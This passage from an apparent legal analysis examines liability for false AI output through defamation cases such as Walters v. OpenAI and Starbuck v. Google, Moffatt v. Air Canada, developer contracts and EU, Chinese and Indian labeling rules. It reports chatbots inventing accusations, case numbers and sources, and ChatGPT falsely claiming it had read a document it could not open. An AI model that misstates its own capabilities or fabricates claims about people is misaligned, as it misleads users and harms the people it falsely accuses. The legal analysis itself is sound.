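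Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the suit did not involve him. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not open links, and its training data ended in September 2021, about 20 months before the foundation sued. It had little to work from except the web address, which contained the foundation's domain name and the word "Complaint".

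Riehl suspected a mistake immediately, since he had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. He asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, and it produced one. He reread the real complaint, searched the web for any embezzlement accusation and found none, and looked up the case number ChatGPT had given, which belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the story was invented. The checks took about an hour and a half, according to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again, but neither could reproduce it.

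Riehl's searches and his call to Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, were verification in the full sense. He also asked ChatGPT for the paragraph, but that verified nothing and only produced more fabricated text. He was unusually well placed to check because he had the complaint and could reach Gottlieb by phone.

### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia a month later. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* let the case proceed in January 2024 without giving reasons. After both sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, finding no factual dispute that required a trial. She gave three independent grounds.

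First, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer as describing actual facts about the claimant. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it that way. ChatGPT's replies had included statements that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the suit began, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fabricated information, and he did not believe this answer.

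The second ground was fault. As Loeb explains, negligence in defamation depends on what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience of its profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable AI developer would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut him. The judge also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. He failed because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

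The third ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him. The law sometimes presumes that a false accusation of crime caused harm, but his admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia also requires a claimant to ask for a correction or retraction before seeking punitive damages, and he had not asked. OpenAI's brief quotes text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit had brought him.

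The facts favored OpenAI so strongly that the case is a poor guide to harder ones. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters should have dropped the suit once he admitted he was unharmed, and draws only limited lessons from the ruling. The ruling also came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

### What counts as careful design

Walters's main argument on negligence was that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer told the court that a prudent person would take care not to release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could then be liable for any error, however hard it had tried to avoid errors. This seems right, since newspaper publishers know that they will print some mistakes next year, and that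 knowledge alone does not make them negligent.

OpenAI's evidence that it had taken care was fairly general. Its expert, Jules White, cited the enormous amount of training data and the use of human feedback to improve the model's answers. He also testified that a developer could not feasibly monitor the factual accuracy of answers as the model produced them, and that any attempt to intervene would undercut the model's main benefit, its ability to write new text within seconds.

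White's point is a good answer to anyone who wants a human editor behind every reply, but it does not settle whether OpenAI could have prevented this error. A clinic at New York University's law school argued in a brief that the judge should ask whether an alternative design would have avoided the false answer (Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*). One possible design is a rule that blocks summaries of unopened links. Ordinary software can recognize a web address, and OpenAI knew that this version of ChatGPT could not open one. The rule would not have required OpenAI to know anything about Walters. ChatGPT's first reply was in effect such a refusal, but it produced a summary when Riehl tried again.

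A claimant who brought expert evidence on a fix like this, including its cost and how many useful answers it would block, would have a much better negligence case than Walters did. White was also describing 2023 models. Many chatbots now retrieve web pages before answering, and a developer can have software compare the answer with those pages. The comparison takes time and will miss some errors, but it is harder to call infeasible.

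Goldman sees a further problem with judging care by industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers with less money may not. The Massachusetts court in *Appleby* avoided a similar problem with newspapers by noting that a whole trade's custom can be negligent. *Walters* does not prevent a later court from applying that principle to AI companies, but a claimant would have to show what the industry should have been doing.

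### What a warning does to the answer

OpenAI warned users in a notice under the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Its terms of use had a similar passage and recommended human review of the output. Cason relied partly on these warnings in concluding that no reasonable user would take the answer as fact. On the question of fault, she found that OpenAI had used reasonable care because it had given these warnings and worked on reducing errors. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* includes passages from the order that show this reasoning.

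AEI illustrates the rule about meaning, which is much older than chatbots, with the preacher Jerry Falwell's libel claim against Hustler magazine over a parody advertisement in which he supposedly described drunken incest. The claim failed because no reasonable reader would have taken the joke as fact. That reasoning applies much less obviously to a chatbot's answer. Unlike someone reading a parody, Riehl asked a factual question, and ChatGPT's answer took the form of a factual report.

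Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware "that it was circulating false information". Cason rejected this because actual malice requires awareness that the specific statement is probably false, not just a general awareness of errors.

Her answer is sound libel law, but it is in tension with her reasoning on meaning. If a warning is too general to show that OpenAI doubted a particular sentence, it also gives a reader little reason to single out that sentence as false. The two positions are compatible only because the caution required of a reader is a lower standard than the serious doubts OpenAI would have had to have. The ruling is therefore easier to defend on the specific signs Riehl saw, such as the reply about having no internet access,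 than on the notice that appeared under every answer, true or false.

Even those signs were mixed, because ChatGPT's later replies included the claim that it had read the document after all. According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, Riehl testified that at one point he wondered whether ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. Riehl was an experienced user who knew Walters personally and had the real complaint in front of him, yet he briefly took the accusation seriously enough to consider this.

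Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it". This standard assumes that a reasonable reader checks answers, which may not describe ordinary users for long. Inforrm points out that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to take its answers as authoritative despite any disclaimer. A developer with a very accurate model could therefore find it easier to show that it took care but harder to argue that nobody believed the answer.

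### A reader who never saw the warning

OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* that users must verify the output and take "ultimate responsibility" for what they publish. Commentators made similar arguments. Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* (2023) suggested that one could almost call Riehl, who wrote the prompts, more liable than OpenAI, though it doubted that either should be liable. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomed the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check chatbot output against better sources.

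This view has a lot of merit. The user has seen the warning, and publishing the text unchecked anyway is his choice.

The argument gets weaker further down the chain. Benesch asks what would have followed if Riehl had published the answer without confirming it. AmmoLand's readers would have seen an article about a prominent broadcaster accused of embezzlement, but not the notice under the text box, the reply about internet access or the knowledge cutoff. A reasonable reader would have taken the article as fact, so the reasoning that made the answer harmless when Riehl read it would not apply to the article.

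Walters would have had a strong claim against Riehl, whose own testimony showed that he seriously doubted the answer. His claim against OpenAI is harder. As the roofer's case showed, the first publisher is liable for foreseeable repetition only if the original publication was wrongful. If the answer was not defamatory when it reached a user who had been warned, OpenAI would not be liable for the harm caused by repeating it. A warning to one person would then protect OpenAI from claims even when the answer was repeated to thousands of readers who never received the warning.

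Suppose the user was a hurried freelancer who believed the answer and sold it to AmmoLand. Ignoring the warning was probably only negligence, and Walters, as a public figure, would have to prove actual malice, so the freelancer's honest belief in the story would be a good defense. OpenAI would rely on the warning in its own defense. A private claimant like the roofer would do better, because he would need to prove only that the freelancer was negligent.

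American drug law lets a manufacturer pass on a duty in much this way. A company can usually satisfy its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor, even if the patient never sees the warning. This makes sense because the doctor is trained to judge the risk and owes the patient a duty of care. A professional editor is a reasonable counterpart to the doctor, but a homeowner who pastes an AI answer about a roofer into a neighborhood forum isn't.

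A court could avoid the problem by asking how the eventual readers would understand a text that the developer expected the user to publish. OpenAI's own evidence was that Riehl often used ChatGPT for first drafts of articles on his website. When a company sells a tool for drafting articles, its intended audience includes the articles' readers, who won't see a warning that is lost when someone copies the text. The same reasoning would apply when an integrator's website shows a developer's output without the developer's warning. No court seems to have adopted this approach, and *Walters* did not require it, because Riehl was the only reader.

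### The complaints in *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he complained to Google about its AI tools for 20 months before the statements he is suing over. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) sets out his allegations, which the Delaware court had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely connecting him with a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails. He complained publicly again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

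The 22 statements in the lawsuit date from August 14 to October 17, 2025, so the first came two days after the second letter. Many accused Starbuck of sexual assault, including at least two that said the victim was a minor. Others described a criminal record or a fictitious former wife, or reported that he had shot a man in the leg. Four statements within a two-week period placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. He alleges that the tools also fabricated their sources. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

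Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's statement that he took part in the riot, but later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal.

### Why the Delaware court set *Walters* aside

Google asked the court to dismiss the case and relied heavily on *Walters*. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused, mainly because the two cases had reached different stages. Cason decided *Walters* after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and believed. A Delaware court considering a motion to dismiss asks only whether the claimant could possibly win if his allegations are true.

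Google argued that its disclaimers made it unreasonable to rely on the answers and disproved actual malice. But Starbuck's complaint did not mention them, and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit. Adams declined to consider them without evidence of what they said, how prominent they were and which users saw them. She left their effect for later in the case, so the ruling does not reject disclaimers as a defense.

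The cases also differed legally. Riehl's disbelief of the answer counted against Walters in Georgia, but Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes in general, whereas Starbuck alleged that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him and ignored his letters. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

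The evidence for deliberate design is weak, consisting largely of the chatbot's "admission" that Google had built in a bias against people its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of constant fabrication and then rely on what it generated about Google. Adams let the allegation stand because she thought it at least possible that the tool could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. The allegation will need much better support at trial, because a model can generate a false account of its own design as easily as a false criminal record.

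The letters are more promising evidence of actual malice, which must exist in the mind of someone responsible for the publication. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not show what its engineers knew. Adams was not persuaded that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, since managing such a tool is a team effort. She also inferred in Starbuck's favor that the letters might have identified the same false statements, although neither side had shown her the letters.

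Google's motion to dismiss raised damages, publication and actual malice. It did not rest on Section 230, so the ruling does not settle whether the statute would protect the company. Adams also did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. *Walters* also survived a motion to dismiss, and OpenAI won the case 16 months later.

### What notice can require

An editor who receives a complaint about a newspaper article can correct or delete the article, because its text is fixed. A chatbot asked the same question again will word its answer differently and may change the content. If actual malice required someone at Google to know about the exact sentence before a user saw it, no complaint could be enough, because the sentence would not exist when the complaint was made.

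A more sensible test is whether the company knew the substance of the accusation. A company that has investigated the claim that Starbuck joined the riot and found it false has that knowledge, whether the next answer places him "at the Capitol" or "among the rioters". A complaint about the riot should not by itself put Google on notice of an invented shooting. But after a series of unrelated fabrications about the same man, Google might be negligent if it kept answering questions about him without some extra check.

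Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this. A developer can remove a bad source from its search results, block a particular accusation, or stop the model from discussing the person at all, but each option is imperfect. Blocking the name is the most reliable, but it also blocks true statements and affects everyone else with that name. Blocking the accusation is narrower, but a filter for "January 6" could miss an answer about "the Capitol riot". A reasonable duty would probably require a serious attempt, not a guarantee that the falsehood never returns.

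Some commentators would make liability depend mainly on notice. In Popular Science's *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims*, the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky raises the possibility of protecting companies that disclaim liability for AI-generated defamation, provided that they act to correct false accusations as soon as they hear of them. She doubts that politicians would handle the issue well. This approach would have favored OpenAI in *Walters*, since OpenAI first heard of the error when Walters sued. It would not help Google much on the facts Starbuck alleges. But it would leave people without compensation for harm done before they discovered the falsehood, which for a business could be most of the harm.

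### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

Wolf River Electric's case against Google shows how that can happen. Late in 2024 the Minnesota solar company's sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Its executives found the false claim in the AI text at the top of Google's results, and the search box suggested searches about a settlement when they typed the company's name. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that they tried Google's correction tools without success and sued in March 2025.

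If Wolf River can prove this, its case has most of what *Walters* lacked. Customers believed the statement and acted on it, the company lost money, and it tried to get a correction before suing. A court may also decide that a local solar contractor is not a public figure. Wolf River would then have to prove only negligence, and how Google handled the company's correction requests would be important evidence. Quinn Emanuel notes that cases are harder than *Walters* when users did not know about hallucinations or a company ignored repeated warnings.

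Google moved Wolf River's case from state to federal court. In July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back, and that request was still pending when Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* described it. Another early suit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, went to arbitration and so produced no public ruling on what a developer owes.

### The product-liability route

Product liability lets people sue over a dangerous design without treating the developer as a publisher. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. American courts have usually refused to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to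 investigate the book's accuracy. The judges worried that authors and publishers would otherwise hesitate to share ideas. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do its job.

A chatbot has features of both the encyclopedia and the software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the design of a chatbot app but not about the ideas and expression in it. This distinction is hard to apply to a false sentence. The sentence is expression, but the claimant may be complaining that the chatbot lacked a safeguard that would have stopped it, such as one that prevents a model from summarizing a link it has not opened.

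In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026, the insurer alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and helped her draft many court filings that the insurer then had to answer. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practicing law without a license. Eran Kahana's *Designed to Cross*, one of the readings listed in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, argues in its subtitle that the case is really about product liability, although the insurer makes no product-liability claim. On that view, the court should examine OpenAI's decision to offer a chatbot that can move from explaining the law to acting like a user's lawyer. But product liability ordinarily covers injury to people and property, and the insurer's loss is mostly legal costs.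 Walters and Starbuck would face the same problem, because the harm they alleged was damage to reputation.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive limits compensation in a similar way, though it settles that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are excluded. The directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, so a company like Wolf River would still need defamation law or another national rule.

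The directive also does not clearly cover a wrong answer that injures someone. Its preamble excludes information as such, including the content of e-books and media files. The EU's highest court took the same approach under the old directive in *Krone* (2021), in which a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's bad advice is no different. The injured user would reply that the advice came from software that had malfunctioned, and that no person wrote it.

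If the user won that argument, warnings would help the developer less than they helped OpenAI in Georgia. The test under the directive is the level of safety the public is entitled to expect, and its preamble says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

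## What integrators and deployers owe under contracts and AI statutes

An integrator, such as a software firm that rents a model for its headline-writing tool, did not train the model and can do little about its general tendency to fabricate. But it chooses the model, the documents or websites the model may search, the built-in instructions and how the answer appears on screen. These choices can introduce errors. Reed and colleagues note that some risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when someone uses the finished product. For instance, a model that summarizes full articles well may do badly when a product has it summarize six headlines in one line.

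### Apple's misreported headlines

In December 2024 Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the United Kingdom, including one that condensed several notifications from the same app into a single line. Some users read, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The BBC complained, but more errors followed in January. One summary had Luke Littler winning the world darts championship before he had played the final. Another had the tennis player Rafael Nadal coming out as gay, when the BBC's story was about a Brazilian player.

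Apple was both the developer and the integrator, because the feature ran on its own model. But much of the problem came from the product's design. Apple chose to merge unrelated headlines, shorten them drastically and show the result under the publisher's name. The BBC could check its own headlines, but it never saw the summaries. Only Apple could have arranged to compare them with the original alerts before users read them.

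Apple first promised an update that would label notification summaries more clearly. It then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. When it brought the summaries back later in 2025, the setup screen warned that they might change a headline's meaning and told users to verify the information.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may also owe its customers reasonable care over what its chatbot tells them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

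Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. In February 2024, it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

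The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. But the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which works the same way whatever the software. Air Canada was also unusually well placed to check the chatbot's answer, because it was about the airline's own policy.

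This kind of claim protects people who rely on an answer, and it usually requires some relationship between them and the company. Moffatt was a customer who bought a ticket because of what he read. The roofer in the earlier example has no such claim against a website whose chatbot accuses him of fraud, because he was harmed by other people's reliance on the answer, not his own.

### What developers' terms require

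An integrator that rents a model also has a contract with the developer. The table compares the business terms in OpenAI's 2025 services agreement with the 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google's terms. For OpenAI's indemnity, it uses the company's *Service terms* (2026). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim.

| Developer | Who must check the output | What the developer disclaims | What it indemnifies |
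|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The customer, which is "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy for its own use | That the service will be free of errors | Claims that the output infringes intellectual property |
| Anthropic | The customer, which must also tell its users to check factual claims independently | That outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors | Claims that the output infringes intellectual property |
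| Google | The customer, which should use discretion before relying on output or publishing it | Any commitment about the content | Claims that the output infringes intellectual property, for certain paid services |

None of the three promises to check an answer or offers to pay if one libels someone. A developer may have to defend its customer against a novelist if the news site's digest copies a paragraph from the novel, but not if the digest falsely accuses the roofer of fraud. The indemnities therefore give developers a financial reason to stop their models from copying protected text, but no such reason to stop them from making things up.

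Even the copyright indemnity depends partly on the customer's care. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer or its users knew or should have known of the infringement. Earlier versions also excluded output that the customer had modified, so a publisher might have lost the protection if an editor corrected a generated paragraph.

In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy went further by treating automatically generated journalism for the public as a high-risk use and requiring a qualified professional to review it before publication. It also made the customer's organization responsible for accuracy. These terms come much closer to a duty to verify than a general warning does, but customers owe that duty to Anthropic, whose main remedy is to cut off their access.

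### Three links down the chain

Suppose the software firm rents a model from OpenAI and sells a digest tool to the local news site, and the model adds the fraud accusation against the roofer.

Under the first contract, the software firm must evaluate whether the output is accurate enough for its product. It can test the tool on sample posts, but it will not read every digest its customers publish. Its contract with the news site will therefore probably contain a similar clause that makes the site responsible for the text. The site may have an editor read the digest, or it may publish automatically and add a line to its terms of use advising readers to confirm anything important. Readers have not promised anyone that they will check, so the last enforceable promise is the news site's, and only the software firm could sue over it.

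The software firm has little reason to do so, because it has lost nothing unless the roofer sues it too, and it may never find out whether an editor read the digest. A clause that makes the customer responsible for evaluating accuracy mainly determines which company is to blame. It does not specify what the customer must look up or require the customer to keep a record.

The roofer cannot normally enforce any of these clauses, even though a check would have protected him. American contract law lets an outsider sue only if the parties intended to benefit him, not if he would merely have been better off. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term that purports to benefit him if the contract identifies him by name, class or description. A clause that makes a software firm responsible for its own use of a model neither purports to benefit the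 roofer nor identifies him, and many commercial contracts expressly exclude claims by outsiders.

In American tort law, someone who carelessly performs a task taken on for another person can be liable to a third party under § 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. For example, an inspector who negligently passes a faulty elevator can be liable to a passenger who never hired him. But the rule covers physical harm, so it would not cover the roofer's loss of customers.

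The clauses could still help him as evidence if he sues for libel. A news site that agreed in writing to check the digests and then published them unread will find it hard to argue that it reasonably trusted the tool.

Publishing contracts usually make the supplier vouch for the text, whereas developers make the buyer responsible for checking it. A freelancer commonly promises a newspaper that an article is accurate and libels nobody, and a syndicator may give its customers a similar promise. A freelancer in Marco Buscaglia's position may have both accepted a chatbot company's instruction to check the output and guaranteed the result to a syndicator. That freelancer is also likely to have the least money of anyone in the chain to pay for a mistake.

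### How the EU AI Act divides the work

A statute can impose duties on companies that have no contract with each other. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, the developer), the provider of an AI system built on it (roughly, the integrator), and the deployer that uses the system in its work (roughly, a business user such as a newspaper). One company can fill several roles, as when a newspaper builds and uses its own summarizing tool.

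Article 53 requires model providers to prepare technical documentation, give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains that a company building on the model can generally rely on that summary. The company has to document only what it controls, such as any further training data and the documents its product searches. This information may help an integrator decide which answers need checking, but Article 53 does not require anyone to check them.

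Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. High-risk systems include software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the high-risk system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

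Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating whether output is correct, but it concerns the system's general performance, and writing news articles is not on the high-risk list. Paul and Nandy also describe a weakness that matters to integrators. In their example, a company rebuilds the document index behind a credit-advice chatbot, and the rate of fabricated answers rises from 4% to 9%. Because the model has not changed, the update does not count as a substantial modification, and nobody has to repeat the formal assessment.

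The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and the duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give August 2, 2028 as the date for other high-risk systems. They also argue that duties based on disclosure by providers work poorly when responsibility is spread over many companies, and that AI agents, which act with little supervision, widen the gaps in what each company knows.

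For ordinary text, the important provision is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. Deployers must tell readers when some kinds of published text are AI-generated. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

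### Who counts as the deployer of a syndicated article

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these roles work in practice. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on July 20 but postponed formal adoption until translations into all the EU's languages were ready.

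A deployer is someone with authority over the use of an AI system, meaning whoever decides to use it and how. A publisher remains the deployer when a freelancer operates the system on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, and a platform or broadcaster that only passes on what others have generated isn't one either. The guidelines strongly encourage such companies to keep any existing label, but the Act does not require it.

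If "Heat Index" had appeared in Europe under these rules, Buscaglia would probably have been the only deployer, because he used the chatbot in his professional work and neither King Features nor the newspapers knew about it. The duty to label would therefore have fallen on him alone, and because he didn't disclose his use of the chatbot, the papers would have had no label to preserve. Article 50(4) also requires that the text concern a matter of public interest. It is doubtful that a list of beach reading qualifies, although the guidelines do include cultural developments that may be the subject of public debate.

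Contracts can fill part of this gap. Under the guidelines, deployers in long production chains should take proportionate measures to keep their labels visible to the final audience, such as adding terms to their agreements with distributors. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* advises companies to review their contracts with journalists, creative agencies and distributors so that the labeling duty falls on whoever decides to use AI. A syndicator could also require its freelancers to disclose any AI use, though it would still depend on their honesty.

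### The exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control.

Under the guidelines, human review in the first condition means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the content, and "fact-checking the accuracy of the content is a minimum requirement". Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its facts and the trustworthiness of its sources. Grammar corrections, cursory approval, automated checks and the mere existence of an editorial policy are not enough. A publisher must still label articles if a second AI system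 reviewed them and an editor only fixed the grammar.

The exemption also stops applying if a model substantially rewrites an article after the editor has approved it. A newspaper that buys a carefully checked article and uses AI to shorten it must therefore review the shorter version or label it.

The second condition requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The guidelines add that readers should be able to easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

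The rule excludes much AI text because it covers only text that a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read. An AI summary of a town council decision on a newspaper's website is covered, but a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user is not. Apple's alerts would probably be excluded too, because each phone generated a summary for its owner. Large numbers of people could still receive such summaries, and no editor would see them.

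### A duty to verify, or a reason to claim review

Under Article 50(4), a publisher can either label a generated article and publish it unread, or have someone review it and omit the label. A labeled article complies with the provision even if it is false. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, states that the disclosure is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

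The provision therefore does not create a general duty to verify. A publisher that neither reviews nor labels an article breaks the law by omitting the label, even if the article is accurate. A publisher whose editor genuinely checks an article but misses one error has complied.

The exemption arguably still amounts to a duty for publishers that want to avoid the label. Readers may trust an article less if it carries an AI label, so a newspaper has a commercial reason to meet the exemption's conditions, which under the guidelines means checking the facts. If courts accept this reading, an editor who only reads a generated article for style could no longer publish it without the label, which would be a considerable change.

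But this reading goes beyond the text of the Act, which doesn't mention accuracy or facts. The guidelines make fact-checking a minimum only for human review. For editorial control, they list it among the grounds on which an editor may reject a text. A publisher could argue that an editor who read an article attentively and had the power to reject it exercised control, even if the editor looked nothing up. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, defines human review but omits the sentence that makes fact-checking a minimum.

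Claiming a review is also easier than carrying one out. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that companies that sign the code commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and that media companies may rely on their existing procedures. Regulators can ask for information about these practices, but a written procedure does not show that anybody searched for a particular book title. In practice, the rule may work rather like libel law, with an obvious fabrication in an unlabeled article as the best evidence against a publisher, because a proper fact-check would probably have caught it.

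The roofer could complain to the national regulator, but the provision does not entitle him to damages. He might still use it as evidence in a libel case, because by publishing the digest without a label, the news site implied that a person had reviewed it. The site would have to show who reviewed it and what they checked, or admit that it had omitted a required label.

### Labeling rules in China and India

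China gives platforms their own checking task. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content as the first nationwide rules to require labels on every kind of AI content in public online spaces. The measures took effect on September 1, 2025. A company that offers a generative service must put a visible label on text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-made and names the company that produced it.

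A platform must then look for the hidden label when someone posts the file. If it finds one, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare any AI content they post. A service may supply content without the visible label at a user's request if it makes the user responsible for labeling and keeps a record for at least six months.

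Under this arrangement, a Chinese platform has to look for signs of chatbot use even if a freelancer conceals it. The EU's rules leave such concealment largely to contracts and encouragement. The platform's check is less reliable for text than for images because copying a paragraph into a new document removes the metadata. Watermarks, which hide a signal in the wording, survive copying better, but according to the EU's code of practice they are often unreliable in passages under about 200 tokens (the short pieces of words that models process).

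India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it and, where technically feasible, embed information about its origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label synthetic posts. However, the definition covers only realistic audio and visual material, so it would include a generated video of the roofer confessing to fraud but not a generated article about him.

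China and India require platforms to check whether content is AI-made, but not whether it is true. A Chinese platform that correctly labels the "Heat Index" reading list complies with the labeling measures, even though the list recommends invented books. India's rules come closer to requiring a check for accuracy because they also require companies to block synthetic media that deceptively misrepresents a person or event, but that requirement does not cover written claims.

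China considered a more direct rule in its separate measures on generative AI services. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version, issued that July, required providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. This is more realistic, but it does not require anyone to check a particular statement.

Other governments have moved in a similar direction. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) studied 409 laws and policies on harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. It found that laws against false statements remain common, but that measures since 2023 have increasingly dealt with platforms' systems, remedies for victims and the origin of content. One difficulty with a public duty of accuracy is that an official may have to decide what is true. A 2023 Indian rule gave a government unit the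 power to identify false online information about the government's own business, but the Bombay High Court struck it down the following year.

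## Court filings: a chain in which every signer must check

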